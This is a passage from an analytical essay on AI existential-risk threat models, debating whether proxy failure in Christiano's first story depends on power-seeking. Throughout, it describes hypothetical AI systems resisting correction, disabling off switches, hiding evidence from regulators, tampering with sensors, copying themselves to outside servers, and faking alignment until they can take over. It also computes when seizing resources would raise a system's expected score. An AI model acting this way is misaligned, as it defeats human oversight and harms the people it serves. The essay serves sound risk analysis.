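Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. His second objection is that reshuffling does not show how any actual agent will behave. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. Swapping the numbers produces a different agent, whose behaviour has no bearing on what the original does. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking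 theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that developers do not choose rewards at random, so we need to know what happens given the choices they actually make.

He also describes a trick that should work by the theorem's reasoning. Developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so most agents should go there. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise Dreamland as shutdown under another name, counting options is a poor guide to what it will do.

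*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives an argument that depends only on the system's actual goal, not on a count of the goals it might have had. If a goal takes time to achieve, a system that is shut down early achieves less of it. A system that resists correction to protect its score is reasoning this way. But the paper concedes that the argument gives only "an incentive, not a prediction", because it does not show how strong the incentive is compared with the system's other reasons.

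Thorstad doubts that trained systems will lack such other reasons. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. Carlsmith, who had anticipated this kind of evidence, expects capable systems to understand what people want and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do while trying to raise a score. Experiments on current models test that more directly.

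Thorstad's demand for a stronger premise is still fair. Minor misalignment, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, would not lead a system to disempower anyone. To do that, a system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value its other goals enough to outweigh it. A system that maximised profit and nothing else would meet this condition, because its objective would give no weight to who controls the future. The risk of disempowerment therefore depends heavily on whether trained systems will pursue their proxies that single-mindedly.

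### Short horizons, limited goals and the odds of success

Even a single-minded system may have little use for power if its goal is short-term. A model scored at the end of each conversation gains nothing from influence that would only help it next year. Many measurable goals are short-term, which gives some reason to think AI systems could optimise proxies widely without seeking power.

Carlsmith agrees that short horizons might help but doubts they will be enough. People want to automate factories, companies and political campaigns, all of which involve long-term aims. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce long-term goals that developers did not choose. A very capable system could also do a lot of harm in a short time.

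Capping the score helps in a similar way, since a system that has reached the maximum cannot raise it further. The system might still seek resources to keep the score there. How much it would risk to do so depends on its other goals.

In a later essay, Carlsmith says that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. A system with some incentive to seek power will do so only if the attempt is better, by the system's own standards, than its best alternative. This depends on how satisfied it is with behaving normally, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what getting power would require, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

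Under the square-root proxy, whether seizing resources raises a system's expected score depends on its chance of success. Suppose a system scores 7.75 by doing its job with 30 units of resources. Seizing another 30 would raise its score to 10.95, but if the attempt fails, its operators will switch it off and it will score nothing. A system that cares only about its expected score should try this only if its chance of success is above about 71%. If success would leave it with a hundred times its present resources, the score would be about 77.5, and any chance above 10% would be enough. If the system also disliked stealing, both thresholds would be higher.

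The case for expecting power-seeking is therefore strongest for systems that could take control easily. Carlsmith notes that such a system would face little risk of failure and could probably find a way to gain power without doing anything it was reluctant to do. Even a slight preference for being in charge might then be enough to make it take control. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He finds it more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

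The power people give AI systems may therefore affect whether those systems later seek more. Owners who keep raising a profit-maximising system's budget may be changing its incentives as well as its means. An attempt to escape their control would probably fail while the system controls one company's spending, but it might succeed once this system and others like it run much of the economy.

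## What makes one threat model a sub-case of another

If Mauricio is right that proxy failure threatens humanity's future only when AI systems seek power, then every catastrophic proxy failure would be a case of power-seeking. Proxy failure might still deserve separate attention. Smoking kills many people by giving them lung cancer, but it is a cause of lung cancer rather than a kind of it, and people can act on it long before there is a tumour to treat.

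### Cause, path and remedy

Two threat models can differ in what goes wrong when people build the systems (the cause), how that fault leads to a permanent catastrophe (the path), or what would prevent the catastrophe (the remedy). They can match on one of these and differ on another, as three imaginary disasters involving software that manages investments illustrate.

- *Capture.* Developers score a system on profit. It gains influence over its regulators and disables its own off switch, because both could reduce its profit.
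- *Betrayal.* Developers score a system on an excellent measure of what its clients want, but during training it comes to want influence anyway. It behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.
- *Dependence.* Developers score thousands of systems on profit. None of them resists correction, but pensions, wages and tax revenue come to depend on them so heavily that no government can afford to change them.

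| Disasters compared | Cause | Path | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture and Betrayal | Different | Same | Limits on the system's access help with both. A better measure helps only with Capture. |
| Capture and Dependence | Same | Different | A better measure helps with both. A tamper-proof off switch helps only with Capture. |
| Betrayal and Dependence | Different | Different | Little overlap |

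The off switch works perfectly well in Dependence, but nobody can afford to use it.

Mauricio claims that Dependence would not be an existential catastrophe unless the systems also sought power. If he is right, the only profit story left is Capture, which is a sub-case of power-seeking. Capture would still have a different cause from Betrayal, and a better measure would prevent Capture but not Betrayal. Power-seeking is not in turn a sub-case of "you get what you measure", since Betrayal involves power-seeking without any bad proxy.

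A separate cause is worth acting on only if removing it prevents the disaster. Most smokers who get lung cancer would not have got it if they hadn't smoked, so quitting helps. But if the system in Capture would have come to seek influence even under a better measure, fixing the measure would only change the disaster from Capture to Betrayal.

### DeepMind's scheme of causes and paths

In 2022, DeepMind's safety team used two of these tests in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorting published threat models by technical cause and by path.

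The technical causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and a threat model can involve both. To tell them apart, the team defines good training feedback as feedback that rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated system would choose. By this definition, one bad rating in a huge set of training data makes a later failure specification gaming, even if that rating probably made no difference. The team acknowledges this drawback. The definition also ignores why a system behaves as it does. Rewarding a system that behaves well only to hide its intentions still counts as good feedback, so Betrayal would be goal misgeneralisation.

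The paths are misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of multiple systems. The team expects any realistic catastrophe to involve many AI systems, so the number of systems does not distinguish the paths. In the interaction path, by definition, the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or move away from. Dependence is a disaster of this kind.

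The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* assigns each threat model to a place in this scheme.

| | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned power-seeking** | Cohen and colleagues' reward-tampering argument | Christiano's second story, Carlsmith's argument, Shah's program search and two others | Two others |
| **Interaction of multiple systems** | Christiano's first story and one other | None found | None found |

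Christiano's stories therefore differ in both path and cause, although both involve specification gaming. But the difference in path depends on how one reads the first story. The team chose to analyse a version without power-seeking, partly because that version differs most from the other threat models. If the first story includes power-seeking, it belongs one row higher in the table, with Cohen and colleagues' argument. So we cannot use the table to determine whether the first story is a separate threat.

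The other entry on the interaction path is a story by the researcher Andrew Critch, in which automated companies compete to produce as much as possible until they use up resources that people need to survive. Replacing any one company would not change the outcome, because competition would push its replacement to do the same. Critch therefore suggests looking for remedies that act on pressures such as competition as well as on individual systems, so the difference in path leads to a difference in remedy. Some commenters doubted that the remedy needs to differ, arguing that such failures would no longer be existential if each AI system reliably did what its operators wanted.

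The DeepMind team said it had not analysed the interaction path much, so the empty cells do not show that the path is unlikely. The team also called the missing combinations a possible gap in the literature and noted that such scenarios could have other technical causes.

### The team's consensus model

The team also looked for a threat model that its members could agree on. They asked which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. The answer doesn't indicate how likely such a catastrophe is.

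In their consensus model, developers scale up existing kinds of neural network, train them with human feedback, and need few more fundamental breakthroughs. One of these systems comes to choose plans by how well their outcomes score on some metric its designers did not intend. This may happen mainly during training with human feedback, which rewards planning much more than the earlier stage of training does. The system then seeks power while hiding its intentions, a behavior the field calls *deceptive alignment*. Developers fail to notice, partly because neural networks are hard to interpret. Important people do not understand the danger, so society responds poorly to any warning signs.

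The team attributed the risk to a mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, with slightly more from the latter. Bad measures thus contribute to the catastrophe, but it happens through power-seeking. The team also said that the threat models involving both causes would still hold if either were absent. In those models, perfect measures would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe, because goal misgeneralisation could still produce a power-seeking system.

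A later commenter on the post, who uses its scheme in talks, still endorsed both the scheme and the consensus model but was unsure how likely deceptive alignment was in large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. That doubt concerns the consensus model's account of power-seeking more than its account of bad measures.

### What researchers thought in 2020

Researchers surveyed in August 2020 gave the first story about as much weight as the other scenarios in the survey. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and received 75 responses. They asked each respondent to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

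Two of the five were Christiano's stories. Another, labelled "Superintelligence", involved a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war between humans that AI makes worse.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Nanda later wrote that a recent survey had narrowly rated "you get what you measure" the most plausible threat model. The averages support this by a small margin, with the first story at 18% and the second story and "Superintelligence" both at 16%. The averages for war and misuse were also between 15% and 18%, and "other scenarios" averaged 25%.

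This lead is too small to mean much. The typical estimate for "Superintelligence" was 13 percentage points away from the average. If estimates for the first story varied about as much, the average of 75 responses could be off by around two points by chance, which is the size of the lead. Every scenario got an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

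The ranking may also depend on who replied. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper, notes a slight tendency for respondents to worry more about scenarios related to their own field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about failures to control optimisation. The difference appeared to be roughly 10% versus 15%.

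In their survey, Clarke and colleagues described the first story as AI systems pursuing easily measured goals and causing people to "permanently lose some influence over the future". They told respondents to exclude cases where the second story or "Superintelligence" also occurred. This made the first story separate by definition, so the results cannot show whether respondents would have separated it themselves.

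The exclusion also did not rule out all power-seeking. The survey described the second story as one in which developers accidentally train AI systems to seek influence, and those systems later fail catastrophically. Capture fits that description poorly because its system pursues profit and seeks influence only as a means. It also fits "Superintelligence" poorly if the system gains influence slowly. A respondent who agreed entirely with Mauricio could have put Capture under the first story and given it a high probability.

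The stories also had different outcomes. The second ended in human extinction or the permanent loss of all influence over the future, whereas the first needed only the loss of some influence. Respondents were supposed to consider only existential catastrophes, but the survey defined these broadly enough to include futures in which humanity survives yet falls "permanently and drastically short of our full potential" because it uses AI badly. One of the survey's authors later acknowledged that the scenarios did not fully exclude one another and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

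The survey shows that, in 2020, many people in the field took seriously the possibility of a catastrophe that began with measurable goals and did not fit the usual takeover stories. It is weak evidence for any claim about how such a catastrophe would happen, and it predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

### Sorting by other features

Some researchers have compared takeover stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take control, and where the systems' goals come from. In both of Christiano's stories, AI improves gradually and many systems end up in control. Of the three features, the stories differ only in the source of the goals, which come from flawed measures in one and arise by accident in training in the other. This comparison therefore gives the stories different causes but nearly the same path, whereas the DeepMind scheme separates them by both cause and path.

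The comparison also assumes that the systems in the first story are highly capable planners. This assumption makes power-seeking easier to imagine but does not imply it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole. The paper, which Nanda co-authored with many others, groups risks into four areas according to their remedies.

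- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intentions.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intentions.
- *Mistakes*: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it would.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

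Shah and colleagues stress that these areas overlap and leave some risks out. Neither proxy failure nor power-seeking has its own area. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that withstand human checking. Such a system is gaming a proxy and need not be seeking power. They also put scheming and the active loss of human control under misalignment.

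They group these problems, including gaming a measure and seeking power, because largely the same defences apply to all of them when a single system is at fault. The main defence during training is better oversight, so that the feedback a system receives reflects what people really want. In case that fails, developers also monitor the system and restrict its access.

Other proxy failures are harder to place. Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, for example, loosened an electricity grid's safety thresholds. This was misalignment if the agent knew that its developers would object, but a mistake if it had no idea of the harm. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the system has learned without reasoning about it, so many proxy failures would qualify as misalignment.

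The distinction matters because Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, and they expect it to work similarly well for AI. This is less reassuring for proxy failure, because testing catches errors that produce bad test results, and the grid agent's changes improved its results. If the tests measure the same proxy that the system is pursuing, the results can improve while the problem gets worse.

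Christiano's first story fits best under structural risks, because it unfolds over years rather than in a short sequence of harmful outputs, and correcting any one system would not stop it. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper's scope because they are hard for an AI developer to address and each may need a tailored solution. Anca Dragan, another co-author, said in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, that she found systemic risks "really hard". She mentioned power-seeking, systemic risks and accidents before turning to her own subject, which she called "optimized misalignment".

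The classifications disagree partly because they sort by different things.

| Classification | Basis for sorting | Proxy failure | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, 2021 | Reasons behind alignment research | A separate threat model | A separate threat model |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | Scenarios for respondents to weigh | A separate scenario, by excluding overlaps | Mainly in the second story and "Superintelligence" |
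| Comparison of takeover stories | Speed, number of systems and source of goals | Gradual, many systems, goals from flawed measures | Possible in any of the stories |
| *Clarifying AI X-risk*, 2022 | Technical cause and path | A cause, which can lead to either path | A path, which can have either cause |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Remedy | Misalignment, mistakes or structural risks | Misalignment |

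Only the 2022 scheme treats proxy failure and power-seeking as answers to different questions. It is therefore the clearest way to state Mauricio's claim that the interaction path does not lead to existential catastrophe without power-seeking.

### What the classification changes

A list of threat models can mislead people who add up the risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe through power-seeking, and 4 of those 10 percentage points come from cases that begin with a bad proxy. Someone who treats proxy failure as a separate threat and adds its 4% to the 10% gets 14%, counting those cases twice.

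If there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which proxies do permanent damage without any AI system seeking power, the total is 11%. Preventing all power-seeking would still leave that 1%. Perfect measures would remove at most 5 percentage points, which are the 4 points where proxies lead to power-seeking plus this additional 1. They would remove less if some of the same systems would have sought power anyway.

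These figures are invented. Mauricio's claim implies that the extra 1% is zero, but the value of working on better measures depends mostly on the 4% and how much of it they would remove. Someone could therefore agree with Mauricio and still think that improving human feedback is among the best ways to reduce the risk from power-seeking.

The classification also affects which warning signs people look for. If proxy failure does permanent damage only through power-seeking, the important signs are in the behaviour of AI systems, such as hiding information or resisting correction. If Dependence is a real possibility, people also need to watch the institutions around those systems. They might check whether a company could still run without its AI system, or whether a regulator could order a change and see it carried out.

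AI companies' safety procedures are better suited to the first kind of check. According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind puts its strategy against misuse into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework. The company defines capability levels at which misuse could occur and links them to test scores. If a model has the dangerous capabilities, the company adds security measures and restricts the model's use.

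A developer could set similar thresholds for deceptive reasoning or power-seeking, since both can show up in tests of a single model. It is much harder to see how such a threshold could detect proxy failure spread across institutions. The harm in Dependence comes from how many organisations rely on the systems and how hard the systems would be to replace. A model that is harmless when one firm uses it could be dangerous when the whole economy does, even though its test scores would be the same.

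Responsibility therefore extends beyond the developer, who can retrain a misaligned system or restrict what it can reach. Shah and colleagues think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, though they expect some technical work to help. If developers learn to train AI systems towards any chosen target, governments could require those systems to meet "fuzzy specifications", meaning standards nobody can reduce to a simple measure. That would reduce the advantage that measurable goals have in Christiano's first story, but governments would have to adopt such rules while they could still enforce them.

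## Whether Christiano's first story includes power-seeking

Christiano did not say plainly in 2019 whether the AI systems in his first story seek power. He came closest when he said that millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals would oppose large attempts to repair the damage. Mauricio took this opposition to be a key reason the damage would become permanent, and cited it when he suggested that the first story was a kind of treacherous turn.

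But AI systems can hinder attempts to fix a problem without aiming to. Suppose a government proposes a law to stop companies' AI systems from manipulating customers. One company's system predicts that the law will reduce profit, so it hides evidence from the regulator, which is power-seeking as a means to profit. Suppose instead that a system advising politicians on how to win votes recommends dropping the law because voters dislike it. They dislike it because another system, which picks news stories for their popularity, keeps showing them stories about the law's cost. Both systems are doing their usual jobs, and neither plans to protect AI from regulation. Christiano's remark could describe either case.

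### Shulman's complaint that readers miss the takeover

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on *What failure looks like*, complained that its wording led readers to imagine a future in which no robot armies seize control. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who wrote that the first story envisioned human irrelevance and not exactly human extinction. Matthews had also taken "influence" to mean influence over other people, such as investors and members of Congress. Shulman thought that by the time of such a takeover, any effective army would consist of robots, and that AI systems with bad proxy goals or a drive for influence would end up controlling it and use it to take what humanity has.

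Christiano agreed that Matthews had misread "influence", since he counted control of the military as a central example of it. He had preferred the word to "power" partly because it was less likely to start a debate about "what is power anyway". But he thought Matthews had described the first story more accurately than the second.

Christiano told Shulman that robot armies were an important part of the second story. He did not see them as a short-term concern in the first, where the only problem is specifying goals. He thought developers could probably train a system to do whatever it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. People would give a terrible rating to a video of a robot killing someone, so the system would avoid killing. But the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated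 for humans.

Shulman replied that Christiano had described in an earlier essay how such training could fail. The essay considered a system whose goal is, in effect, to make its sensors show good things happening. The system can do this by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, which is much easier. People might catch a simple trick by checking the system's actions, but not a complicated plan. For instance, the system could put a copy of itself on an outside server to help organise an attack on the sensors.

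Christiano answered that he was describing the problem, not the most likely outcome. His median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to fail narrowly, having at least learned to prevent the most overt failures, such as corrupted sensors and killings. Most ways of corrupting a sensor go through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI system could notice and respond to with a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

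The first story, as he explained it to Shulman, therefore has three stages:

1. AI systems pursue measurable goals and avoid the harms that people can easily recognise.
2. Humans lose the ability to steer society, although nothing they can see looks badly wrong.
3. AI systems take over by force, perhaps about a year later.

The gap is short because Christiano expected dangerous AI to arrive shortly before a "singularity", a period of explosive technological growth driven by AI, when a single year could bring enormous change. He conceded that the story was misleading in this respect. He wrote that if a structure surrounds the sun to collect its energy in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone really cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on the earlier period because that was the last time people could have done something.

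Christiano's answers establish that the story ends in a takeover, but leave two possible explanations for it. He also told Shulman that inner misalignment, where a system's own goal departs from its training objective, is the only reason to worry about an AI system killing everyone. That suggests the takeover comes from systems like those in the second story. But a system could also corrupt its sensors purely to score well, and Christiano expected the protection against this to fail eventually. The takeover would then result from pursuing the measured goal itself.

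Shulman doubted that the middle stage could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and with its help they would largely reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximising social media. People who had lost the power to reverse those harms would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The one exception he could imagine was a patchwork of states, in which AI systems might take over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

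### Ngo's reading and Christiano's reply

About two years after the post, alignment researcher Richard Ngo asked Christiano what kind of system the first story was about. Ngo had read the first story as being about narrow systems that understand little of the world and find what works by trial and error, and the second as being about systems that understand the world in detail and act to achieve goals. If the systems in the first story overcame human objections through a deliberate plan, they sounded to him more like misaligned agents than narrow optimisers of a measure.

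Christiano said he had not intended any such distinction. The systems in both stories understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals. People do the trial and error. They don't understand what their systems are doing, so they try different ones and keep those that get good results.

Ngo gave Facebook's news feed as an example of something that pushes the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano replied that a news feed steers the world towards polarisation in roughly the way a toaster steers it towards toast. Improving a toaster does not give it more control over the future, and he was concerned with systems whose ability to steer grows as the technology improves. Repeatedly testing two versions of a product and keeping the one that performs better would be closer to what he meant, at least if companies did it across more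 users and longer periods. He added that if Ngo counted everything that steers the future as an agent, the story was about agents.

The systems in Christiano's first story can plan, so the story can't be separated from power-seeking by treating them as simple recommenders that can't plan and therefore can't seek power as a means to anything. Power would at least be useful to them, because many of the goals Christiano has in mind, such as profit, are easier to achieve with more resources.

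Christiano also said he was "pretty agnostic" about whether AI systems would optimise the measured objective. They might instead pursue unrelated values that arose during training, or some complicated mixture, and part of his point was that which of these happened did not seem to matter much. Ngo asked why he had then called the story "You get what you measure". Christiano answered that people get what they measure in the first story but not in the second, although he expected real failures to be a mixture of the two.

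Christiano then described how one story could turn into the other if a system learns to aim for whatever its evaluators would rate highly. Sensors record an event, the recording goes into a dataset, and the training program uses that data to adjust the network. The system could be trying to affect the data at any of these steps. He thought that, taken to the limit, this basically leads to maximising influence, so that the story "continuously fades into scenario 2". This is his clearest statement to Ngo that pursuing a measure could itself produce power-seeking.

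Ngo was still not convinced that "going out with a whimper" would be a catastrophe. He asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones, and suggested that the systems might not let them. Christiano gave other reasons first. The problem might be very hard, people might waste effort on irrelevant research, or they might have too little time. He found it quite plausible that massive investment would begin only five to ten years before a singularity.

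Eventually people might try to replace the systems and fail. Christiano thought this could look like the second story, or it could look fine to people because they had permanently lost the ability to perceive or act effectively in the real world. He expected that the first story might end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to put up a fight. He considered such disorganisation fairly likely if there was a catastrophe, and possibly the most likely way to fail. In that case, the systems might never need to resist correction, because nobody would seriously try to correct them.

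Ngo withdrew his original reading and said he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it, but he still disagreed about what training would produce. He argued that developers need very cheap feedback to train a system but can use more expensive checks of a deployed system's work. A system that had learned to game the cheap feedback would not have been trained to game the expensive checks, so those checks should reveal the problem. If a misaligned system passed them anyway, Ngo expected it to be deceiving people as a means to some other goal. He found it hard to imagine a system that would do this without also deciding to take over the world.

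Christiano expected a smaller gap between training feedback and later checks than Ngo did, because both depend on how good the results look to people rather than how good they are. A system that learned to get good ratings after a week might still get them after a year, and developers would keep trying different systems until they found ones that also did well on the later checks. A system could then go on looking good without secretly planning anything. In Ngo's view, the systems that escape detection are mostly the ones that would take over, which leaves very little room for a version of the first story without power-seeking. Christiano's view leaves more room, at least until the systems begin to interfere with the checks.

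### Later writing and the reply to Mauricio

Christiano returned to the subject in 2021 with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. An "outer" failure is one in which developers train a system on the wrong objective. The story therefore has the same kind of cause as "you get what you measure", and Nanda described it as outlining a related threat model. But when Mauricio first questioned Nanda's list, he said that Christiano's recent writing on outer failures seemed to emphasise deception and adversarial behaviour, such as hacking sensors, which seemed "pretty treacherous" to him.

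People usually correct a system in response to something they observe, so a system that controls what they observe by hacking a sensor can avoid correction without disobeying any order. Whether this is power-seeking depends on why the system does it. If it alters a camera only because the altered picture gets a higher score, the loss of human control is a side effect. If it alters the camera so that nobody will retrain it, or copies itself to an outside server to protect the hack, it is seeking power as a means to its score. As with the tampered thermometer, a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to move from the first case to the second.

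In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano used "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. He planned to begin by explaining why AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity unless people deliberately change how they deploy AI. His definition makes it easier to describe the first story's ending as a takeover, because humans in that story lose any real ability to influence society's direction. But the definition covers only the result, which people could bring about by handing control to systems that never sought it.

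When Mauricio repeated his argument under Nanda's follow-up post, someone replied in support. They thought any proxy failure bad enough to be catastrophic is a "subset/framing/whatever" of misaligned power-seeking, because power-seeking is the main thing that makes the problem permanent. They also thought proxies might make it harder to use AI for complex tasks that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance, but they considered this a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of the education system, and not an existential risk in itself.

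The reply is a little weaker than Mauricio's claim. Calling power-seeking the *main* way the problem becomes permanent allows for other ways, even if they are much less likely, whereas Mauricio allows for none. The phrase "subset/framing/whatever" also leaves unclear whether the first story is a subset of power-seeking, meaning one type of it among others, or a framing, meaning another way of describing the same danger. Mauricio noted that one aspect of the story, the idea that optimising hard for one goal is very bad for different goals, was closer to a framing of power-seeking risk in general.

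### Two theses with one name

DeepMind's safety team read the same discussions for its 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, which calls the original post "somewhat ambiguous" about power-seeking and adds that follow-up comments suggest Christiano imagined it was present. The team still left power-seeking out of its version of the story, to distinguish the story from other threat models and because many people picture it without power-seeking, as Matthews did in Vox.

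"You get what you measure" has therefore become the name of two different theses:

- AI systems that pursue measurable goals will seek power to achieve them, and this will make humanity's loss of control permanent.
- Humanity could permanently lose control to AI systems that pursue measurable goals, even if none of those systems seeks power.

Christiano's comments fit the first thesis better on the whole, since he expected a takeover to follow and thought the pursuit of ratings would gradually become the pursuit of influence. His suggestion that people might never organise any resistance comes close to the second. But knowing exactly what he meant would not settle which thesis is true. He could have had power-seeking in mind throughout and still have unintentionally described a way for humanity to lose control that does not require it. Mauricio claims that no such way exists. To assess that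 claim, we need to know what could stop people from correcting a faulty system that does not resist them.

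## The argument that proxy failure becomes permanent only through power-seeking

Mauricio believes that people would eventually correct any faulty AI system that did not seek power. His argument amounts to the following, though he did not set it out as numbered premises.

1. The first story is an existential catastrophe only if its bad outcome becomes permanent.
2. People correct faulty proxies unless something stops them.
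3. Of the problems that alignment research deals with, only power-seeking AI could stop them permanently.
4. So the first story is an existential catastrophe only if it involves power-seeking AI, which makes its catastrophic versions a sub-case of that threat.

The first premise is fairly uncontroversial. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) pointed out that the AI systems in the first story do not directly cause human extinction. The story therefore needs *lock-in*, where a state of affairs becomes permanent and people can no longer correct it.

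The premise that people correct faulty proxies also has good support. Profit is a poor proxy for what benefits society, because it ignores costs to third parties such as pollution. But Nanda observed that taxes and laws have kept the world far less polluted than it could have been. Ngo expected unusually strong public support for stopping a slow catastrophe, because the harm would be unprecedented. He noted that governments already regulate finance, healthcare and education heavily to prevent much smaller dangers.

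Nanda thought this process might break down for AI, depending on three factors:

- *Pace*: how fast developers build and deploy the technology. Governments have struggled to regulate drones and social media, and AI may leave them even less time.
- *Comprehensibility*: whether people can see what a system is doing and why. It took a long time to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, because the link is noisy and the disease takes years to appear.
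- *Lock-in*: how hard it is to fix a problem that people have noticed, and how much resistance they meet. Everyone can see the harm from carbon emissions, but economies depend on fossil fuels.

Mauricio supports the third premise by elimination. Clarke's post describes five mechanisms that could lock in the first story: short-term incentives, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity, dependency, and opposition by the AI systems. Mauricio looked for one that could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without depending on power-seeking, and found none. This does not rule out mechanisms that Clarke did not think of. But Mauricio had also argued more generally, in an earlier comment to Nanda, that misalignment in any sufficiently competent agent creates an incentive to deceive people, and that people have strong reasons to build such agents.

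### Short-term incentives

Companies want profits and politicians want to be re-elected. If AI helps with these aims, anyone who refuses to use it will probably lose out to someone who does. They may all keep using it even if they know that stopping would make everyone better off in the long run.

Clarke's example is predictive policing in the United States. The algorithms are biased against people of colour, and nobody knows how to define fairness as an objective for an algorithm. But a police department with a limited budget can meet its crime targets more easily with a cheap algorithm than by hiring staff to think about bias. A chief who stopped using the algorithm might see reported crime rise, which would hurt their career.

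In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah wasn't sure this example shows short-term thinking. He said that someone with complete control and a long view might still choose a biased algorithm that lowers both crime and costs over more expensive policing with only human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the algorithm could entrench it or set a precedent, which would matter more as AI systems became more capable.

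Mauricio objects that these difficulties already exist, and that they make the problem hard to fix without making it permanent. He sees no reason why they would get much worse over hundreds of years unless AI systems seek power.

Whether a bad proxy is likely to become permanent can depend on whether the chance of fixing it falls over time, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If people have a 10% chance of fixing the proxy in each decade, the chance that it is still in place is about 12% after 200 years and about 0.5% after 500 years. If the chance of fixing it also starts at 10% but halves every decade, there is about an 81% chance that nobody ever fixes it.

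Mauricio's objection therefore works well against short-term incentives on their own. Such incentives explain why correction is difficult, but not why it would keep getting more difficult, unless competition among automated companies steadily intensifies. Clarke largely agrees, using short-term incentives, regulatory capture and ambiguity to explain why society would come to rely on AI systems with bad proxies, and dependency and opposition to explain why that reliance would be permanent.

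### Regulatory capture and the scope of alignment

People who profit from AI systems with bad proxies may use their influence to block restrictions on those systems. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to introduce new rules. The company knew by then that its handling of user data and the spread of misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 presidential election.

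Mauricio replies that the worry here is that the companies controlling AI have bad values and might act on them permanently. If that is the main danger, focusing on intent alignment makes little sense, because it would only make AI systems better at doing what those companies want.

This excludes regulatory capture by definition. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide what alignment researchers should work on, but it narrows Mauricio's conclusion to the claim that no plausible "alignment-relevant" threat model of this kind falls outside power-seeking AI. The conclusion does not settle whether AI systems' pursuit of profit could ruin humanity's future, because it leaves out cases where the fault would lie with the companies.

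How much the restriction excludes also depends on what "alignment" means. Nanda told Mauricio that he counted any technical research that reduces existential risk from powerful AI as alignment, including research on cooperation. Mauricio preferred to reserve the word for work that aligns one thing with another, though he thought there was a good argument for including cooperation between groups of humans and groups of AI systems.

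Some cases of regulatory capture seem relevant to alignment even in Mauricio's sense. An executive might sincerely want to help customers but have an AI system that wrongly reports they are delighted, because it has learned to produce good survey results. The executive might then lobby against a new law, believing it would hurt those customers. Better alignment would help, since the system isn't doing what the executive wants, but a person is blocking the correction. This could continue forever only if every later executive and regulator were fooled too, which depends on how well people can judge the results of AI systems.

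### Ambiguity and the ability to see a fault

People may disagree about whether anything is wrong. Clarke notes that it is easier to argue for something when clear measurements support it. In the first story, people who think the world is doing well can point to rising incomes and falling crime, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be. Clarke compares this to disagreements over whether capitalism is good in the long run, which depend on whether growth produces new technology fast enough to make up for the harm it does along the way.

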